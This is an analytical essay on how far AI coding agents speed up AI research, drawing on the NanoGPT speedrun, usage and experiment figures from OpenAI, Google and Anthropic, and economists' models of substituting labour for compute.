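METR expected the effort to rise as contestants used up the easy ideas, and was surprised that it stayed level. The two contestants said that their own software and intuition had improved, but that good ideas had become harder to find. Better tools may therefore have kept progress from slowing without making it faster. The estimate is rough because it relies on memory and on an AI model that often misjudged the hours. It also leaves out the time of researchers whose ideas the contestants borrowed.

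The contestants spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. One spent about 20 hours tinkering on a single record before seeing any sign of success. Once an idea worked, finishing it was usually quick, and in one late case took ten minutes. Each contestant had spent just $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records, and one said that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". A coding agent helps people in this position mainly by reducing the time it takes to test ideas that fail.

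Agents test ideas in large numbers. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how agents made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks on the company's idle chips. They competed in a separate track of the contest, where the aim is to reach the target loss in as few training steps as possible. The best human result was 2,990 steps, and the agents reached 2,930, an improvement of 2 per cent. They made no progress when the company told them to use only new ideas.

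METR's own tests of agents in the main contest had a similar result. METR allowed up to $10,000 per attempt, mostly for computing. The two best models it tried, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, made training about 1.5 and 1 per cent faster respectively, roughly as much as one or two human records do. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 versions, most of them small changes to the settings. METR thought its setup wasted a lot of computing, so a better one might have achieved the same speedups for less money.

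Newer models have done better. In August 2026, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reported on 18 models that started from 3,290 steps and had no internet access. The best, Claude Fable 5, got down to 2,726 in just under nine days, while a human contestant had claimed a record of 2,600. Giving every model the same number of experiments barely changed their ranking. The stronger models were more careful about retesting doubtful results and removing changes that had stopped helping.

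The speedrun therefore fixes what counts as success but doesn't limit how much work people put into it. Shorter runs also reduce the computing each experiment needs. The computing once needed for a single 45-minute run is now enough for about 35 runs, and agents can use them all.

### When the target moves

Any improvement in training can produce either a faster run or a better model. Suppose that doubling the length of a run lowers the loss by 0.1, and that a new method makes training twice as efficient. A team that needs a loss of 3.28 can now reach it in half the time, while a team that always trains for an hour will reach 3.18 instead of 3.28. Contestants in the speedrun get no credit for a loss below 3.28, so they gain nothing by running for longer.

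Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* describes one improvement as both a lower error and faster training. In a contest with a small, fixed amount of computing, the company's system lowered the error score from 0.9372 to 0.9109, which the company also describes as reaching the old score 1.3 times faster. Q Labs' Slowrun contest limits training to 15 minutes in one track and an hour in another, and the lowest loss wins. A better method there produces a better model rather than a shorter run.

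Ordinary research is more like the Slowrun, except that researchers can also increase the time and budget. If last year's best paper reached 3.28, this year's has to beat it, and both teams can use the same new tools. A team that stopped as soon as it matched the old result would finish early but have little to publish. AI companies are under similar pressure, because customers compare a new model with its current rivals, not with models from five years ago.

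The two measures can differ widely, as they do for GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2019. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2026), calculated that the original training took 168 hours and cost about $43,000. In January 2026, he could train a slightly better model in just over three hours for about $73, partly because of better chips and partly because of methods from the speedrun. Training time had fallen by a factor of 55. Meanwhile, the leading companies had moved on to larger training runs. By 2025, xAI was spending 90 days training Grok 3, using about 180,000 times as much computation as GPT-2 had needed.

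The same invention can both shorten the time needed to reach a fixed goal and help build larger models. One of the speedrun's first records came from Muon, a new method for deciding how to adjust a model's numbers, which cut the time from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. Muon was later used to train two large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Kimi K2 took about 1,600 times as much computation as GPT-2, so its developers evidently did not use the saving just to reach GPT-2's level sooner. Muon may still have helped them finish Kimi K2 sooner, but checking that would require knowing what model they would have built without it.

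## What did AI companies' researchers do with coding agents?

Researchers at AI companies have used coding agents to write more code, run more experiments and fix technical problems that used to delay them. Anthropic's models seem to be improving about twice as fast as before, but no company has published how long it takes to reach a fixed research goal with and without agents.

### More agents and more experiments at OpenAI

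OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the most detailed figures. At the start of 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI made only modest use of coding agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, and the heaviest tenth of users were each using more than $7,000 worth. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

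OpenAI's staff presumably don't pay these prices themselves, so the figures don't show that they would find the agents worth $600 a day. But the agents run on chips that the company could otherwise use to serve customers or run experiments.

Before June, agents ran for fewer hours in total than the research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. A growing number of researchers run four or more agents at once, and those agents can start others, so one person can account for many of those hours. The figure measures how much researchers use agents. It is weak evidence of how much more they produce, because an agent can be much slower or much faster than a person, depending on the task.

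Researchers also ran more experiments. The number per active experimenter rose through 2026, and in August it reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. The rise coincided with wider use of Codex, but OpenAI points out that its compute had also grown significantly since 2025.

Either more chips or coding agents could explain the increase. If a team that runs ten experiments a month gets 50% more chips, it can run 15 without help from agents. If the team already had spare chips but no time to write the code, agents could produce the same increase without new chips. Dividing the number of experiments by the compute they used would help separate the two explanations, though not completely, because the experiments may also have changed in size.

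The average leaves out people who run no experiments. If agents let some of them run their first few, the total number of experiments could grow faster than the average, because these newcomers would pull the average down.

OpenAI doesn't expect research to progress as fast as these counts. Researchers have to design an improvement, write tests for it, build software to try it at scale, catch the bugs and work the result into the company's main training run. A failure at any stage can hold up the rest. Many staff nevertheless feel that agents are speeding up research, and OpenAI considers the figures consistent with that.

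The figures are also part of a policy argument. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI published them the same weekend its chief scientist called for mandatory safety rules and for AI companies to slow down.

### Which work grew, and which barely did

OpenAI sorted the output of researchers' agents into six phases of research that Epoch AI had defined: deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing the results and communicating them. In January, agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August, output had grown in every category, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs, but high-level planning remained a very small share.

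OpenAI measured output in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model produces, which makes planning look like a small part of the work. A program can take thousands of tokens, while advice to drop one line of research and pursue another may take only a few dozen. But OpenAI also reports that people still set research priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue.

Some of the clearest evidence of saved labour comes from technical help. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments weren't working. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions and spent the time improving its systems instead, much as Anthropic's staff put time into fixing papercuts. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of OpenAI's main internal support channels, and the company knows of no other human-run channel where questions increased to make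 up for the drop. Experiments per person rose over the same months, so researchers seem to have needed less help from colleagues with each experiment.

Agents still needed a good deal of attention. OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether agents had succeeded at each task, and found that success rates generally rose between January and July. But researchers had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that OpenAI estimated would take a person four to eight hours.

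The amount of code can grow without the rest of the research growing as much. A commenter on Kwa's estimate of the value of Anthropic's code considered what would happen if researchers needed code and other work in fixed proportions, and used to spend 20 hours a week on each. Even if coding became instant, they would have only 40 hours for the other work, so they could do only twice as much research and would need only twice as much code.

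Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code. Either researchers can partly substitute code for other work, or they don't need much of the extra code. Another commenter described a form of substitution in product development, where people test more ideas in code because each test is cheaper, but find good ones about as often as before.

### Where did OpenAI's chips go in August?

In August, new security rules at OpenAI created a small natural experiment by changing what researchers could do for reasons unrelated to their research plans. The company had already paused some training in July after a security incident. On 7 August, it also required researchers to run Astra, a class of powerful models, in more secure environments because early evidence suggested that Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities.

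OpenAI tracked how researchers used chips for reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes. In the week after the new rules, chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent. Chips allocated to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the fall.

These percentages imply that for every 100 chips in use before the rules, about 25 were for Astra-class models and 75 for other models. Afterwards, about 10 were for Astra-class models and 88 for other models, so total use fell by only about 2 per cent.

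OpenAI thinks researchers moved some of their training and experiments to other models, and its staff reported finding new uses for the chips. If so, the researchers had other experiments waiting or could think of some within days. Otherwise they would have left many of the chips idle, so this is good evidence of unmet demand for compute, at least at the price researchers faced.

That price was close to zero, because OpenAI already had the chips. Once Astra work could no longer use them, almost any other experiment was worth running. The experiments that replaced it may have been nearly as valuable, or so unpromising that researchers had put them off for months. The allocation figures would be the same either way, so they can't show how many more experiments OpenAI would run if it had to buy chips for them.

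The July disruption also makes the comparison less reliable. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the Astra-class chips were running tests of new security and safety measures, and some of those tests may have been about to finish anyway. Teams working on other models may also have been restarting training that the earlier shutdown had interrupted. If so, part of the 17.2 per cent rise was a recovery rather than a response to the new rules.

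One use of the chips became harder while the others cost the same as before. Nothing became cheaper, so this should not be called a rebound of 85 per cent. The researchers' coding tools did not suddenly improve either. Agents may have helped them set up replacement experiments quickly, but OpenAI had no comparison group without agents to test this.

We can't tell the number of experiments from the number of chips either. A team could have used 13 extra chips to start several small runs or to enlarge one it had already planned. But if researchers were keeping almost all their chips busy before and after the change, faster coding could not have increased their total computation by much until OpenAI bought more chips. Unless each run became more efficient, extra experiments would have had to be smaller or run later.

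### An outside estimate of engineers' output

Outsiders can't count OpenAI's experiments, but they can examine Codex's public code. Epoch AI estimated how long each pull request would have taken without AI, which provides a partial check on the claim that staff are producing much more.

Epoch AI took the median of its three AI models' time estimates for each pull request and split it evenly across the days the contributor worked on it. A 30-hour change made over two days would add 15 hours to each day. Epoch AI then added up the hours for each of the 41 core contributors on every day they worked. The first and last quarters in the table are incomplete.

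| Quarter | Working days counted | Days with at least 12 hours' work | Days with at least 24 hours' work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

The 2 per cent for the first quarter represents only two days, so the second half of 2025 is a better starting point. From then, the share of days with at least 24 hours' work rose from about 1 per cent to 8 per cent. Most of the increase came in 2026, when OpenAI's researchers also began to use agents heavily.

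The estimates are rough. On a typical pull request, the highest of the three was 2.5 times the lowest. If every estimate were double the true figure, a day estimated at 24 hours of work would really represent 12, which a determined engineer could do without AI. But an error that stayed constant over time would not explain the rise. Epoch AI also told the models to judge a change by its difficulty instead of its length, which should limit the effect of wordy AI code.

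Even in the second quarter of 2026, three-quarters of the days contained less than 12 hours' worth of work. The largest gains came on a minority of days, which is easy to miss in a simple average of how busy people were. Codex is a product, so the estimate supports OpenAI's claim about writing code but can't confirm that its researchers made discoveries sooner.

### Google's two accounts

According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, the share of Google's new code written by AI rose from 25 per cent in October 2024 to 50 per cent by autumn 2025 and then to 75 per cent. Developers review the AI-written code.

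Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on a new model, found no significant acceleration of the company's AI research and development as a whole, although AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved.

In late November, however, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). He did not claim that the process ran without people.

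Both accounts could be accurate. The October report covered Argon, the first of four Gemini 4 models, and Kavukcuoglu spoke after Google had released the other three. He was also answering a different question. If each improvement had become harder to find, AI could do a large share of the work on every new model, and so be a major factor in the gains, without making progress any faster than before.

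The four releases between 13 October and 18 November are weak evidence of faster research. The models offer different combinations of speed and depth, so Google may have used its extra capacity to produce more versions, rather than to release the first one earlier than it would have without AI.

### How soon do better models arrive?

The nearest thing to a measurement of that is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reports that since October 2025 Anthropic's models' scores on an index combining many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

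This estimate comes closer to measuring a fixed-size speedup than a count of code or experiments does, because each score on the index is a level that a model either reaches or doesn't. A level that would once have taken Anthropic a year to reach now takes about six months. But the index mostly covers tasks with clear answers, and other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Including models from other companies gave 1.4 times, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

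METR compared two periods, and agents were not the only thing that changed between them. It tentatively guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Readers can't fully check this reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

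*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI must be a plausible cause. Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that it might meet the threshold imminently. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

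Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI gave Anthropic a strong reason to buy more compute for experiments, because researchers who can write code faster have more ideas ready to test. If Anthropic's compute grew in proportion to its researchers' gains, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. Some of the faster progress would then come from demand expansion, with cheaper code leading Anthropic to pay for more experiments.

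The chips that Anthropic bought because of coding agents count toward AI's contribution if the question is what would have happened without the agents, but not if it is what agents could achieve with a fixed supply of chips.

Public research showed less sign of acceleration, at least until the summer. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), published in August, found no appreciable acceleration overall in the record of algorithmic optimisation, the search for more efficient ways for computers to solve problems. This was puzzling, because in January one group of researchers had improved on the best known results for all five optimisation problems they tried, using a simple model and very little computing. AI companies had also announced many efficiency gains in their own systems. Gains they kept to themselves, however, might not appear in a public record.

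Google's ordinary engineering work provides the clearest comparison with a fixed job. The Decoder reports that agents and developers there completed a complex code migration, which means moving a program to a different system or language, six times faster than a year earlier. A migration has little room to grow because it is finished once the program works in its new form, whereas a research team looking for a better model has no end point unless it sets one.

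In autumn 2025, OpenAI announced that it would have an "automated research intern" by September 2026. By this it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company says it reached the goal on time, and it now aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. But meeting the first deadline doesn't show how late the system would have been without coding agents, and OpenAI may well have expected their help when it chose the date.

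## Do more and larger experiments bring research goals closer?

More and larger experiments bring a research goal closer when chips are available to run them and the experiments give researchers an answer sooner than they would otherwise have had it. Otherwise, researchers do more work without reaching the goal sooner. Published estimates of how well extra labour can make up for a shortage of chips disagree too much to show how often the extra work fails to help.

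### A ten-day research cycle

The researcher in the earlier example spends five days coding an experiment and five running it, until a coding agent cuts the coding to one day. The same experiment then takes six days instead of ten, so the answer arrives 1.67 times as fast. Even instant coding could only double the pace. If the researcher keeps to a ten-day cycle, perhaps because the team compares results every other week, each experiment can run for nine days and be 1.8 times as large, but the answer arrives no sooner.

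If the computer was already constantly busy, the researcher can't run more experiments or larger ones. Suppose two researchers share one machine, and each codes for five days while the other's experiment runs. The agent cuts coding to one day, but each researcher then waits four days for the machine before running a five-day experiment, so both still finish one experiment every ten days.

The gain also depends on whether each experiment needs the result of the one before. Suppose a goal takes ten experiments and the researcher has sole use of a machine. If each experiment builds on the previous result, the agent saves 40 days, cutting the total from 100 to 60. If the experiments are independent, the researcher can code the next one while the current one runs, even without the agent, so the agent saves only four days, cutting the total from 55 to 51.

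In one project, coding took up very little of the schedule. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an AI agent that spent about ten weeks testing designs for machine learning models. Roughly 90 per cent of that time went on training or waiting in a queue and 10 per cent on the agent's own activity, so an infinitely fast agent would have saved about a week.

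Faster coding speeds up small experiments more than large ones. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies, who said that coding time typically limits small experiments. If an experiment takes five days to code and half a day to run, cutting the coding to one day makes the whole experiment 3.7 times as fast. If it takes 30 days to run, the same cut makes it only 1.13 times as fast.

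### What does the next experiment add?

Researchers usually try their most promising ideas first, so the experiments that cheaper coding adds tend to be less promising. Returns diminish even if researchers choose ideas at random. Suppose the value of ideas follows a bell curve. On average, the best of ten ideas will be 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical one, the best of 100 will be 2.5 better, and the best of 1,000 3.2 better. Each step takes ten times as many experiments and adds less than the one before.

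AI agents show a similar pattern. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), 20 agents working independently achieved 60 to 94 per cent of the gain from about 100, depending on the task. The bell curve would give 74 per cent. *ResearchGym* (2026), which tests agents on real AI research problems, found that most gains came early and progress typically levelled off after about nine hours. After that, agents used much of their computing for retries, debugging and experiments similar to ones they had already run.

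Agents' progress may level off partly because they lose track of long projects, which would be a flaw in the agents and not evidence that good ideas had run out. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) supports this explanation. On one of its four tasks, a team whose agents periodically discarded their past sessions finished 15 per cent ahead of agents that worked separately and kept theirs. But on the task closest to ordinary machine learning research, improving the training of a small language model, four separate agents did no better than one.

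METR argues that even if an agent can beat a human on a budget of $1,000, a second run will add less than the first. An agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, and the first run uses up many of them.

More experiments also produce more false positives. In METR's NanoGPT tests, two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, seemed to make training faster, but the gains disappeared when METR tested their final programs again. Training times vary by chance, so anyone who tries enough versions will find some that look faster. If 100 useless changes each have a typical random error of 1 per cent, the best will look about 2.5 per cent faster, which is more than the real gain of 1 to 1.5 per cent from the two best models in METR's tests. Somebody has to repeat the promising runs and study the results, and this work grows with the number of experiments.

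Small experiments, which coding tools speed up most, can also mislead researchers about what works in large models. One of Forethought's interviewees said that training on human feedback might not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2, although it works with GPT-3 and GPT-4. A researcher who tested it only on small models would have dropped a good idea. Conversely, Whitfill and Wu (2025) point out in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that algorithms that work well for GPT-2 might work badly for GPT-4.

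Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite estimates that better algorithms have made the main stage of training about 1.5 times as efficient each year for small models and 2.5 times for the largest. To show what this could mean, they describe an extreme case in which

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the compute used for training. With A at 200 and T at 100, capability is 10,000. Doubling A changes nothing, because there is too little compute to make use of the better algorithms. Doubling T quadruples capability. If real models behaved like this, a company could make discoveries faster and still have to wait for chips before its models improved.

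### When extra experiments do help

A larger experiment can save time if it makes a second one unnecessary. Suppose the researcher's six-day experiment sometimes gives an unclear result and needs one repeat, while the enlarged ten-day version always gives a clear one. If the short version is unclear half the time, it takes nine days on average, which is still faster. The ten-day version is faster on average only if the short one is unclear more than two-thirds of the time.

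Testing several ideas at once can save much more time. Suppose a researcher needs one idea that works, and each has a one in ten chance. Testing them one at a time takes ten experiments on average, which is 100 days without the agent and 60 with it. With the agent and five machines, the researcher could code five ideas in five days, run them all together and get five results every ten days. A working idea would then turn up after about 24 days on average, and the researcher would run about 12 experiments instead of ten. With only one machine, the runs would queue, and the search would take at least 50 days on average.

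*ENPIRE* (2026) is a real example of the five-machine case. Each AI agent tried out ways of training its own robot, and the agents copied successful methods from one another. Adding more agent-robot pairs sharply cut the time they needed to find a method with a high success rate. But this meant adding robots as well as agents, which is like buying more chips as well as coding faster.

A wider search can also help when the number of experiments stays the same. In *AutoScientists* (2026), agents improved the training of a small language model through five-minute runs on one chip. Three teams of agents worked on the model's design, the training schedule and the method of adjusting the model. From the tenth experiment onwards, they were ahead of a single agent that had run the same number. Sharing results also seems to help as the number of agents grows. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with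 Parallel Agent Teams*, going from 10 to 20 agents raised the score by 1.27 per cent per extra agent when the agents worked in teams, and by half as much when they worked alone.

Researchers can also use cheap labour to plan. *PrimeScientist* (2026) describes a system that spends much of its budget on deciding what to try. With the same total number of tokens as other systems, it got similar or better results from fewer attempts.

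*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) separates coding, which determines how quickly a project can set up experiments, from research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. In its forecasting model, further improvements in coding matter less and less as experiments use up the available compute, whereas better taste makes each experiment more valuable. Many of the model's numbers are intuitive guesses, as its authors acknowledge.

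Forethought's interviewees disagreed about how much it would help to choose experiments better. One suspected that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, and that better selection could therefore help a great deal. Another thought that many people already choose well, and that random variation in results limits how much anyone could improve.

Better code can relieve the shortage of chips directly. If two researchers who share a machine use their waiting time to cut each run from five days to four, each can finish an experiment every eight days instead of every ten.

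### The substitution formula

Economists who study this question usually combine research labour and compute in a formula with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

research effort = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here K is compute for experiments, L is labour and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, again measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other. If σ is below 1, the two are complements, and a fixed supply of compute limits research effort however much labour there is. If σ is 1 or more, there is no such limit.

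The table shows the factor by which research effort grows when labour increases and compute stays the same. Labour and compute have equal weight, and each starts at one unit.

| σ | ρ | 5 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −∞ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.67 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.1 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.2 | 10 | no limit |
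| 2.58 | 0.61 | 2.7 | 35 | no limit |

The ten-day cycle corresponds to the row for 0.5, because coding and computing take equal time and happen one after the other. Coding five times as fast raises the pace 1.67-fold, and instant coding doubles it. The shared machine corresponds to the row for zero, because only more computing would produce more experiments.

With a fivefold increase in labour, the growth in research effort does not depend much on σ unless σ is close to zero. For σ between 0.5 and 2.58, research effort grows by a factor of 1.7 to 2.7. With a hundredfold increase in labour, the factor ranges from 2 to 35. Uncertainty about σ therefore matters much more for forecasts about millions of AI researchers than for estimates of the effect of a tool that makes one person's coding five times as fast.

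### What do the estimates show?

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of four AI companies: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. If labour and compute can easily replace each other, a company should use much more compute per employee when compute becomes cheap relative to wages. For example, if wages doubled relative to the price of compute, a company would use six times as much compute per employee with a σ of 2.58, and the same amount as before with a σ of zero.

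Whitfill and Wu got a σ of 2.58 when they measured compute in the usual way, by number of operations. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. But the companies' largest models also grew. If a company has 100 times as much compute but its main model also needs 100 times as much, it can run no more full-size experiments than before. When Whitfill and Wu instead counted experiments close to the size of the largest models, they got a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

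The first result implies that cheap labour can largely make up for scarce chips, and the second that it can hardly do so at all. Neither is reliable. The data consist of 27 yearly observations, the wage figures are partly pieced together from job advertisements, and the staff numbers include people who do no research. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They call the results of such checks qualitatively similar, but 0.89 would make labour and compute complements instead of substitutes.

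The biggest weakness is the figure for research compute. Whitfill and Wu relied on a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. This fixes the number of full-size experiments in advance, so the second estimate, as they acknowledge, could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different figure, an Epoch AI estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10 per cent. The two sources may define research differently. The results could be biased if the true ratio changed over time, but not if the assumed ratio was wrong by the same factor every year.

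Epoch AI had earlier used economists' estimate that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7. If AI research were similar, unlimited labour could make it only about six times as fast. Tom Davidson replied in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, which asks whether AI could improve its own software faster and faster without more chips. He argued that factory studies are weak evidence about AI research because they typically cover changes of about twofold in the ratio of labour to capital, and because they measure the effect of more workers, not of cleverer or faster ones.

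Davidson also argued that researchers can run more experiments on the same number of chips. If they make training twice as efficient, they can run twice as many experiments on models of the same ability. A sceptic could reply that only experiments close to the size of the largest models count, and that those models keep growing. But Davidson says that the world's capacity to run such experiments has fallen considerably over ten years, and that progress did not slow down.

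His best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, which puts σ between 0.83 and 1. This estimate relies heavily on his judgement that unlimited labour would speed up AI research at least thirtyfold, which is close to the claim in dispute. He accepts that a sceptic could believe the maximum speed-up is lower.

The ceilings in the table also depend on the starting point. A commenter on Davidson's post illustrated this by imagining an AI company whose only computer is a man with an abacus. If its researchers assumed that labour and compute were in balance, they would calculate from the same formula that modern chips could make their work only a few times faster.

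Forethought asked its interviewees to imagine 30 digital copies replacing each employee and thinking 30 times as fast, which makes 900 times as much labour, while compute kept growing as before. They guessed that AI progress would be two to 20 times as fast, which corresponds roughly to a σ between 0.5 and 0.93 with equal weights in the formula. Most of them named the running time of experiments as the main constraint, and one said that experiments were already waiting for compute. OpenAI's rapid reuse of chips in August 2026 is consistent with that. However, Forethought interviewed only five people, from its own professional networks, in March 2024.

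The formula also treats labour and compute as separate, although coding agents use compute to do labour. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. This takes little compute from experiments if the share is still small, but if it keeps growing and OpenAI can't buy chips fast enough, agents will compete for chips with the experiments they set up.

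Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the earlier estimates of σ inconclusive. They suggest that the best test would be for an AI company to randomly vary how much labour and compute its teams get and compare their progress. A cheaper test would be to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Limits to working in parallel

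If researchers duplicate one another's work, progress speeds up by less than the increase in research effort. Economists model this by raising research effort to a power, λ, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls the "stepping-on-toes parameter". If λ is 0.5, doubling research effort makes progress only 1.41 times as fast.

Epoch AI economist Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this correction is too generous, because with any positive λ, enough researchers could still achieve any speed. Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

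AI research has the same problem, since each step of a training run depends on the one before. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but they don't shorten a series of experiments that each depend on the previous result. Large numbers of AI systems doing research would also have to learn from one another's results and avoid repeating one another's work. Trammell expects this to be easier for machines than for people, because new copies start with the same knowledge and need no training. But copies of one model also share its biases, so they may all overlook the same idea.

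Trammell leaves open whether these limits will hold AI research back. Better tools for dividing up work could raise the limits as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, but hardly anyone has measured whether they do. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, for a fixed period, to see at what group size extra agents begin to duplicate work.

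*AIRA_2* (2026) proposes a formula for the performance of a group of research agents on a scale from 0 to 100:

performance = 100 × g ÷ (g + 1), where g = α × log(γt + 1) × log(βN + 1).

Here N is the number of agents, t is the time they have, and α, β and γ are constants (this γ is unrelated to the one in the CES formula). Because of the logarithms, agents are a poor substitute for time. If β were 1, a group of 9 agents would have to grow to 99 to make up for a halving of the time factor, log(γt + 1).

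AIRA_2 uses a formula with diminishing returns built in, so the formula's shape is not evidence that returns diminish. The formula also implies that performance approaches 100 as the number of agents grows, however short the time. Trammell's factory shows why that can't hold in general, although the formula may still be a good guide for moderate numbers of agents.

### Faster research or more research?

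Research is faster if the team takes less time to answer a question it had already set. If the team runs more or larger experiments but answers that question on the same date, it has only done more research. The table applies this test to the ten-day cycle.

| What the researcher does with the saved time | When results arrive | Type of gain |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the same experiment and starts the next at once | Every 6 days | Faster research |
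| Enlarges each run by 80 per cent | Every 10 days | More research |
| Waits for a full machine | Every 10 days | Neither |
| Shortens runs on the full machine to four days | Every 8 days | Faster research |
| Tests five ideas at once on five machines | Five every 10 days | More research, and faster if the goal is one idea that works |

An experiment that is 80 per cent larger may give a more accurate answer on the same day. This makes the researcher's work more valuable, but it brings the goal closer only if the better answer lets the team skip a later experiment.

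OpenAI's researchers each ran more experiments in 2026. They may have been completing a chain of necessary steps sooner, or testing ideas they would once have skipped, and a count of experiments can't show which. To tell the two apart, a company would have to write down a goal and an expected date before adopting a tool, then keep the goal unchanged until someone reached it.
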